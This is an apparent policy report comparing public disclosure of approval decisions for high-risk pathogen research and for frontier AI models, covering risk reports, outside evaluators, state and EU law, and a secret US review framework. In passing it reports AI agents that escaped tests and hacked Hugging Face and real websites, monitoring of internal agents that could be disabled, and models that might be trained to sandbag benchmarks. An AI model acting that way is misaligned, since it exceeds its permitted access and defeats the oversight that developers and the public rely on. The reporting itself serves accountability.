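| The agency's yearly report on reviewed research | The White House science, budget and national security offices | None |
| An institution's yearly report on risky work without federal money | Its main federal funder of life sciences | None |

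The yearly public report improves on the HHS framework, which had no equivalent. The ITPRB will serve every federal funding agency, not just one department, and the U.S. government does not distinguish between recommendations for and against a project, so refusals should appear too. But the clause requires only a report "on recommendations", so the ITPRB could satisfy it with a page of reasons for each project or a single line of totals.

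The exceptions for security, business information and personal data are broad. The ITPRB must leave out anything that "might compromise" security. A university redacting its committee's minutes must meet a higher standard, because NIH's guidance refers to details that would directly compromise security.

The clause on members' names is in a part of the policy with "Transparency" in its heading, so the drafters may have meant the ITPRB to publish the names, but they did not state this.

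No clause requires a funding agency to announce or explain its decision on a reviewed project. An approved project will normally appear in a grants database, but a refused one would not. A reader could match a database entry to an ITPRB recommendation only if the yearly report gave enough detail to identify the project.

Fast-track reviews may be even harder to follow. Agency heads can request one during a declared health or farming emergency, or when research is critical to national security, if its potential benefits exceed its potential risks. The ITPRB must be able to finish within 30 days. Its fast-track recommendations belong in the yearly report like any others, but the security exception could remove many of them.

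The policy also requires universities to avoid releasing information that compromises security or business interests. Each university that proposes potential DGOF work needs its own review body of at least five members. The government encourages universities to include local residents on these bodies, but it also suggests non-disclosure agreements for members who see sensitive material, so a resident who helps assess a project might be unable to tell neighbours about it.

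Research without federal money is the most protected from disclosure. An institution that receives federal life-sciences funding must report once a year any of its research without federal money that is or might be DGOF, and the agency treats the report as proprietary "as appropriate". NIH's draft biosafety policy, by contrast, would require a university to post minutes on many of the same projects. A company laboratory with no federal funding would have no duty under either policy.

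Outsiders can still request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but that can be slow. For example, U.S. Right to Know got NIH's 2016 emails about the Wuhan grant years later, through a lawsuit.

### Does the new review body exist yet?

The White House released the policy on 28 July 2026, eight days after the date on the document (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Agencies had 90 days to set up the ITPRB, so the deadline passed in October. In early December, ASPR's page had a heading for 2026 reviews but listed no reviews, members, charter or criteria. ASPR had announced only that a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that works for the government under a long-term contract, would run the ITPRB to preserve its independence, and that further details would follow "at a later date".

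The lack of reviews is not suspicious in itself, because there may be no decisions to report. According to Cobb, research that agencies flagged during the 2025 pause stays suspended until the new guidance and review system are ready. The ITPRB could, however, publish the names and criteria before its first review. If its reporting year starts when it begins work, its first public report is unlikely before late 2027.

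### One experiment, three dates

Suppose a university wants NIH money to alter a bird flu virus and test whether it spreads between ferrets. A resident of the same city wants to know who approved the work and why.

In January 2019 the panel had published its eight criteria, but not that it had already cleared two pathogen projects. *Science* reported the approvals a month later, and anyone could look up the award in NIH's database. Anyone could also get the local committee's minutes by writing to the university. The panel's members, conditions and reasons were secret.

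By late 2025 the resident could find the old project on ASPR's list, with its referral year and outcome but still no rationale. If the university had submitted the experiment to its biosafety committee again that autumn, the minutes should have gone online after the next meeting. They would have named the lead scientist and the virus, described the risks and containment, and recorded the vote. That would have been the fullest public record of the experiment yet, but NIH could not have paid for the work because it had suspended such funding in June.

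Under the 2026 policy, the original experiment would probably be ineligible from the start. Its aim is to make a virus more transmissible, which is one of the seven listed outcomes, and a flu virus that spreads between mammals could plausibly do great harm. If the scientist therefore never applied, the federal government would make no decision that it could publish.

The scientist might instead redesign the work around a weakened strain and submit it as potential DGOF research. GAO notes that a university's reviewers must approve a proposal before the funding agency reviews it, so the local record could be published first. Suppose the biosafety committee votes in January and posts its minutes in February. The ITPRB receives the file in March and makes its recommendation in June, the agency awards the grant in July, and the ITPRB publishes its yearly report in October. The resident would know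 about the local safeguards five months before the grant. They would learn of the ITPRB's recommendation three months after the grant, when the work might already have begun.

If the ITPRB advised against the project and the agency agreed, the agency would not have to announce its refusal. The resident would have the February minutes and whatever the ITPRB chose to include in October.

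## What do AI developers publish about decisions to train, use or release a model?

AI developers publish a lot when they release a model, less about models that only their own staff use, and very little about decisions to start or continue a training run. No outside committee votes on developers' plans and posts its minutes, as a university's biosafety committee must. The US government has begun to review some models under a framework it has not published, so outsiders depend mostly on what developers write about themselves.

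Developers publish three main kinds of document. A safety framework states in advance which abilities count as dangerous and what the company will do about them. A system card, which Google calls a model card, describes one model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually on the day of release. Risk reports, which cover a company's models together, come closest to giving the company's reasons for its decisions.

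### Release

OpenAI has made an unusually clear promise to give reasons. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it said it would publish the tests it ran before a major release, the results for each dangerous ability, and its "reasoning for the deployment decision", though it may redact or summarise these to protect safety and intellectual property. Its system cards contain far more evidence than HHS released about the flu projects. They usually show which danger threshold a model reached, how it scored and which safeguards OpenAI added. The reasoning tends to be a short judgement that those safeguards are sufficient, and the cards do not usually show whether anyone in the internal safety group disagreed.

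Anthropic publishes system cards and risk analyses. Google DeepMind publishes model cards and, since launching Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, has also published separate reports on the tests that its *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for. Timing has been a weakness. In March 2025, Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published the model card with its case for release.

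Outside reviews can also come after a release, when hindsight affects them. In March 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, although it thought several steps in the argument were weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence on release day, so METR's agreement is better evidence of how the release turned out than of whether the original case for it was good enough.

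### Internal use

Anthropic has published the most about models in internal use. It began with a trial run in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which it released with an internal review by two named colleagues and an independent review by METR. Most pathogen reviewers have never disclosed this much about who checked a decision and what they thought of it.

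In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic revealed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), staff were using Model 2, the more capable of the two, heavily for writing software and automating engineering work. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests.

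Some of the disclosures were embarrassing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not applied its bioweapon filters to 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors over 11 months. The company also downgraded a verdict it had published in February. Readers could see this change only because the company had published both judgements.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was less useful as a record of the decision to use Model 2 internally. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it described the situation on 15 July, a month before publication. Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outsiders learned of the model only after staff had come to rely on it. The report has a section on the review before internal deployment and another in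 which Claude criticises the company's risk assessment. But Anthropic issues these reports periodically, so they serve more to justify an existing situation than to announce a decision.

Neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework commits the company to publishing regular reports on models it uses internally. Google DeepMind said it would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments. It also said it aimed to tell governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public, but it did not promise to tell the public.

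Outsiders have published some of what developers leave out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so that it could assess the danger of AI agents working inside the companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. This pilot assessed risk across the companies, not any company's decision to deploy a particular model. METR (2026) has since argued for periodic assessments of whole companies instead of the usual assessment of one model when it goes on sale to the public.

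### Training

AI developers publish least about decisions to train a model, though they sometimes announce that they have paused or slowed development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after internal tests found significant progress in cybersecurity and in coding with little human help, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to the following week's *X-Risk Weekly*. One of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

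These announcements told the public the outcome and the cause. But a company has an obvious reason to publicise a pause, because it makes the company look careful, and no such reason to publicise an ordinary decision to continue. None of the three developers routinely publishes a reasoned decision to begin or continue a particular training run. OpenAI proposed in September that developers document the safety of large runs in advance, but this would create a record for managers to read, not a published one.

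Anthropic says in its policy that its risk reports will explain whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. The benefits section of the August report discusses the value of Anthropic operating as a frontier company at all. That may be the best place to look for the company's reasons, since it rarely decides on one training run in isolation. But readers still can't tell why Anthropic approved Model 2's training, or what result would have made the company stop.

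Some dangers appear before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A thorough system card would not have helped either, since developers write system cards at the end of development.

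### What outside assessors may say

Anthropic shows a few outsiders more than it shows the public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not share everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It therefore gave a METR team access like that of its own employees and asked the team to publish reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto what the six evaluators publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions of sensitive findings, as EconoTimes also reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

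In November 2026, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements sensibly include work on training and internal use, where OpenAI publishes least. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning to date. Apollo will test whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, and whether any tried to during internal use. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

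The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside the company. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report any refusal to confirm.

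*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce's published findings will therefore cover only models that already have a public system card. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI, and it will report which requests for access the company declined.

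The table sets these terms beside those of two METR assessments of Anthropic, published on 20 October and 5 November.

| Assessment | What the company may remove | What the assessor may still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Any part, or the whole review | Whether Anthropic redacted anything (it did not) |
| METR's November study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted evidence, and whether findings depended on it |
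| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Critics have focused on how much access evaluators get. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that they would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved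 in advance. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for such arrangements yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The access terms also limit what an assessor can tell the public about an approval. An assessor who cannot read staff messages or speak freely to staff can judge whether the company's conclusion was right, but may have little to say about how the company reached it. They are unlikely to learn, for example, that a safety researcher argued unsuccessfully against a release.

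### METR's October review

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, is the best available evidence on whether a redacted record can mislead its readers. The three researchers examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' wishes. They worked only from the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new terms, so it could have vetoed the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

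METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, not on the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. It considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The redactions are relevant to the disagreement about safeguards. Anthropic uses automated systems to check what its models do inside the company, and researchers read about 50 suspicious sessions a week. Anthropic admitted in the public report that this monitoring did not cover all work by AI agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. It withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and the text used to train future models. One serious lapse was also public. Mowshowitz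 pointed out that Anthropic had run a test in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that it noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No one has shown that anything in the public version was false. A careful reader would have known that the monitoring had gaps, but would probably have underestimated how serious they were. A redacted record can therefore mislead by omission, even when the company marks its cuts and has a sensible reason for them.

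The omission did not change the verdict in this case, because METR's agreement rested on the models' limited abilities. It matters more for the next decision. As models improve, Anthropic will have to rely less on those limits and more on its ability to catch misbehavior, which the public version made look stronger.

METR's review only partly corrected the impression. Readers now know that the monitoring is worse than it looked, but not by how much, and they learned this more than three months after the date the report covered. The correction also depended on Anthropic choosing not to use its veto. The embedded METR team's terms remove that weakness, but a reviewer working from a company's own document can still miss whatever the company never wrote down.

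### A sentence about a factor of two

METR found another gap between the two versions of the August report, this one directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Under its policy, Anthropic can treat a model as having reached that threshold if progress runs at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Reaching the threshold could require an outside review of a heavily redacted report.

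In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

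The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which is the most important information when an estimate is very close to the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the company's oversight trust had not asked for an outside review of the report. METR could make the comparison because Anthropic voluntarily gave it the private version.

For the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers saw internal training data and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic left the conclusions intact but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival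 developers move faster. METR could describe some of what was missing, but readers had to take its judgement on trust more than it thought ideal. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

In these reviews, METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticised the arguments for them, including in its May review of the February report's section on automated research (METR, 2026). If Anthropic had published only its conclusions, METR's agreement would have looked like an unqualified endorsement.

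### What the law requires

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a developer to publish an approval decision and its rationale. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to requiring developers to publish their procedure for making such decisions. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

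A company could meet these duties without stating why it judged the remaining risk acceptable or who made the decision. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. It does not require developers to announce a decision to train a model.

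SB 53 is more demanding about redactions. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. That exception would probably protect a sentence like the one about a factor of two, since it reflected the company's central estimate. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its risk reports go beyond what the law requires.

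From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to the Californian law. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments dropped that ban, which was the rule most likely to have made developers justify individual releases.

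The European Union asks for the fullest explanation of these decisions but keeps most of it from the public. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed, including any role outsiders played.

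That is a full rationale, of the kind Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted from HHS. But the developer has to publish only a summary of the report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but it may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The developer also has to file the report only when it puts a model on the European market, so a company would probably not have to file one for a model it keeps for its own research, as Anthropic kept Model 2.

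## Why did the secret US framework for reviewing AI models cause a dispute?

The dispute arose because outsiders could not see what reviewers were looking for. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for examining frontier AI models before release, showed it to selected companies and declined to publish it. The European code of practice, by contrast, is public. HHS did not announce its flu approvals in 2018, but it had at least published the eight criteria behind them.

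### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, and its text is public in the Federal Register. The order creates a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

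The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order classifies the benchmarking, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it.

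The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a window before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have a model before everyone else does.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the framework's tests as assessments of what a model could do in a cyberattack. The order mentions no tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or might act against its developers, although much of the companies' own reports is about these two dangers.

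Giving the NSA the central role also made public reporting less likely. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, but NIST's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had published evaluations of some Chinese models. The order left NIST with a consulting role and put the main measurements in a classified process, whose findings CAISI could not publish. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to give the job to a civilian agency, wants oversight to be "where it can be seen and questioned", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook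 private* (Nolan, 2026).

### Interventions before the rules were ready

The government began intervening in releases while officials were still writing the framework. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of executive power, says the bureau had never used the authority behind the directive for a comparable purpose. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for an undisclosed group of trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its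 forthcoming models to government-vetted partners.

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called this a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House shaped the industry case by case without clear rules. A published framework could have ended that complaint.

### What the framework contains

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the text with a larger group. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present.

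Nobody has published the framework, so outsiders know about it only from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model must be closed-source, meaning that others cannot download and run it. It must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either of these two conditions. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to release.

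That last request limits what the review can achieve, because by then the developer has already made its training decisions and may have used the model internally for months.

A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), on 9 September, reported that officials had not let the companies that were shown the final text scan or photograph it, so they were relying on memory. The companies did not know who would review their models, how to start the process or exactly which models it covered. One source described the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The text also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, although an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

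### Can the government stop a release?

On paper, the US government cannot use this framework to block a model's release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that the relevant section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. A developer could decline to submit a model, or submit it and then release it against the reviewers' advice.

In practice the government has other powers, including compulsory export controls, as Anthropic discovered ten days after the order. A company deciding whether to volunteer knows that the government can use them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

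The evidence for that label is suggestive but thin. The bureau's directive suspended two models for up to 18 days, and OpenAI went along with a request. No company has said publicly that it suffered for refusing a review, or that reviewers turned a model down. Protect Democracy overstates the case in Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, when it describes the executive branch as "now choosing which companies can release their products". The public record supports only the claim that the government can delay a release and has forced a delay at least once.

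The framework has also influenced who may test a model. The UK's AI Security Institute usually examines new models before release. According to Politico's sources, cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request, saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the government had been applying an unpublished general rule that affected an ally's safety testing. Neither company had responded to Kelly by publication.

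### The campaign to publish it

Both supporters and usual opponents of stronger federal AI rules criticized the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Thierer, who usually opposes such rules, expected the closed process to produce something more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach.

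In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises their argument as one about competition as well as safety, because the largest developers had seen the rules and everyone else had not. Two days after the first reports of the letter, CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

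On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent freedom-of-information requests to four agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It also requested the same records on Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse in which AI companies help find and fix software flaws. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records, though the framework later proved to be a single seven-page Word document.

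Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court for a quick ruling, partly because new models were already going through the review under rules that outsiders could not examine in time. A California state senator and business people submitted supporting statements. The business people included Chavez (2026, *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*), who builds and invests in AI start-ups, and Rothrock (2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*), whose company makes AI software for lawyers and had sued the government in June. Both represent businesses that depend on frontier developers' models and can lose access to them overnight, a much larger group than the developers themselves.

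The first release came quickly, with the White House science office handing over 132 pages by mid-September. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly all of the pages were redacted, though they contained signs that two senior technology officials had joined the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court that narrowed the request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the cyber director's office announced that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records,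 which is the best primary evidence of what exists.

| Withheld record | Length | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity statute; privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | 24 May | Privilege |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same statute; commercial confidentiality |

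The dates show that officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the framework was final. The government had not announced this, and some companies must have been taking part by then. The index lists only one record on the government's legal authority, the draft order, which was written before the President signed the final one. This does not prove Protect Democracy's claim that the framework has no legal basis, because a government needs little authority to run a voluntary programme. But it leaves unexplained what authority would apply if taking part stopped being voluntary in practice.

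Bot Mutiny reported on 6 November that it had found no court ruling on these grounds. No reports of a ruling or of the text's release had appeared by early December.

### The government's reasons

The White House has said little in defence of the secrecy. On 3 August its official acknowledged that the framework was not classified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", without explaining why. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for a reason. In *SCOOP* (2026), people defending the decision to The Daily Signal cited national security and said the document was still evolving.

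The argument that the framework should stay secret because it is still evolving is weak. Agencies routinely publish drafts and revise them, and AI developers publicly revise their safety frameworks. The White House also described this framework as complete.

By October, the government's main argument for secrecy was national security. The cyber director's office claimed that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is plausible for the benchmark. Foreign governments could learn from the test tasks which attacks US agencies consider feasible, and a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to hide its ability or to score just under the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of the secrecy, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

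The case for classifying the framework is harder to make. Freedom-of-information law allows agencies to withhold a record on national security grounds only if it is properly classified. Yet an official implied in August that the framework was unclassified, and staff from a range of companies read it the next day. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, under strict conditions, so the August and October positions do not necessarily contradict each other. But the government would have to explain what changed in between.

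The other legal grounds fit some records better than others. The cybersecurity statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, so it applies less obviously to a text that the government wrote for companies to follow. The privilege for internal deliberations normally covers advice given before a decision, so it fits the draft order better than the finished framework. A separate privilege for presidential communications is broader, however.

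The government also said it could not reasonably separate and release any part of the 60 pages. This is hard to believe of the framework, because the order already lists most of the topics it had to cover, and news outlets reported the exclusion of downloadable models within a day. Some passages, such as those on how to store a model during a review, might help a thief, but a definition of "state of the art" that the companies themselves find vague would not.

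### Do secret rules favour large companies?

The coalition's complaint about competition has a weakness, since the companies excluded from the briefing may be those that needed it least. Sources told Axios that many developers of less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. Developers of models that anyone can download are exempt, and the text reportedly says that it does not restrict such models after release. Smaller companies also attended the August meeting, which counts against any claim that only the largest developers had access to the text.

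Some of the complaints about secrecy are still valid. A growing company cannot tell how close it is to the threshold, so it cannot plan for a month-long review or the security it requires. Semafor's sources worried that firms without a briefing might not volunteer, which would leave gaps in the government's coverage. Developers of downloadable models cannot count on staying exempt, because The Daily Signal reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were able to suggest changes to a draft that their future competitors have never seen.

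The largest advantage may go to customers rather than developers. A trusted partner can use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in its own software before rivals or attackers get the model. The order lets developers and the government choose these partners together, and the index shows that the lists came from the developers' own customers. A small hospital network or software company that buys from none of these developers has no published criteria to meet and no obvious way to apply, which harms it even if it never builds a frontier model.

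Secret rules also make it impossible to rule out favouritism. Protect Democracy points to the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies that limited how it could use their technology. Nothing public shows that reviewers have treated any company unfairly under the framework. But if they delayed one company's model but not a similar one from another company, outsiders would have no published standard to compare the two cases against.

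### Rules, results and decisions

In a "secret review", the government may hide its rules, its findings about a particular model, or its decision. Each kind of secrecy needs its own justification, and the AI and flu cases differ on all three.

| What the public can see | US reviews of AI models, 2026 | US reviews of flu projects, early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | An executive order; no framework, tests or threshold | Eight published criteria |
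| Results | No government findings; developers publish their own tests | No risk assessments |
| Decision | No official list; some interventions known through companies and the press | No announcement; awards in a grants database |

Critics of the flu approvals could ask how the panel had applied its criteria, but critics of the AI reviews do not know what criteria a model has to meet. However, the flu approvals stayed out of the news for months, while a worldwide suspension of two popular models is impossible to hide. A request to hold back a model that the public has never heard of is much easier to keep quiet.

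Publishing the framework would therefore only partly answer the complaint that outsiders cannot judge the reviews. Outsiders could judge whether the process was sensible, but they would need some of the results to judge whether reviewers were right about a particular model. The government has a better case for delaying the release of results, because a finding that a model can break into a certain kind of system helps attackers until those systems are repaired. That case weakens as repairs go out, and system cards already include some cybersecurity results.

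Of the records the government has admitted to holding, the 28 withheld messages are the closest to approval decisions. Each names organisations that could use an unreleased model, and publishing those names could expose a company's customers or show hackers where to look for a copy. Once the model is on general sale, though, these concerns apply to the names but not to the fact that officials cleared a group of partners, the number of partners or the date of the clearance.

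## Do published decisions make review better or more trusted?

People who want approval decisions published usually expect more accountability, because outsiders could catch mistakes, compare cases and check that reviewers had followed their own criteria. They also expect the public to accept decisions more readily once it can see them. Publication can bring one benefit without the other. METR's October review, for instance, improved accountability by casting doubt on Anthropic's monitoring, but it also gave anyone who had relied on the public version of the risk report a reason to trust the company less.

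### What outsiders can catch

The best evidence for accountability in this field comes from individual cases. Jesse Bloom could challenge the Wuhan grant's exemption, and METR could check Anthropic's claim about its research speed, only after seeing reasons or evidence that had been private. A reader who knew only that NIAID had exempted the Wuhan experiments could not have checked the decision.

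Approval decisions are hard to compare. HHS's panel reviewed four projects in about six years, too few to show a pattern even if it had explained every decision. AI developers make many more decisions, but each company judges its models by its own framework, so two companies' approvals may differ only because their frameworks do.

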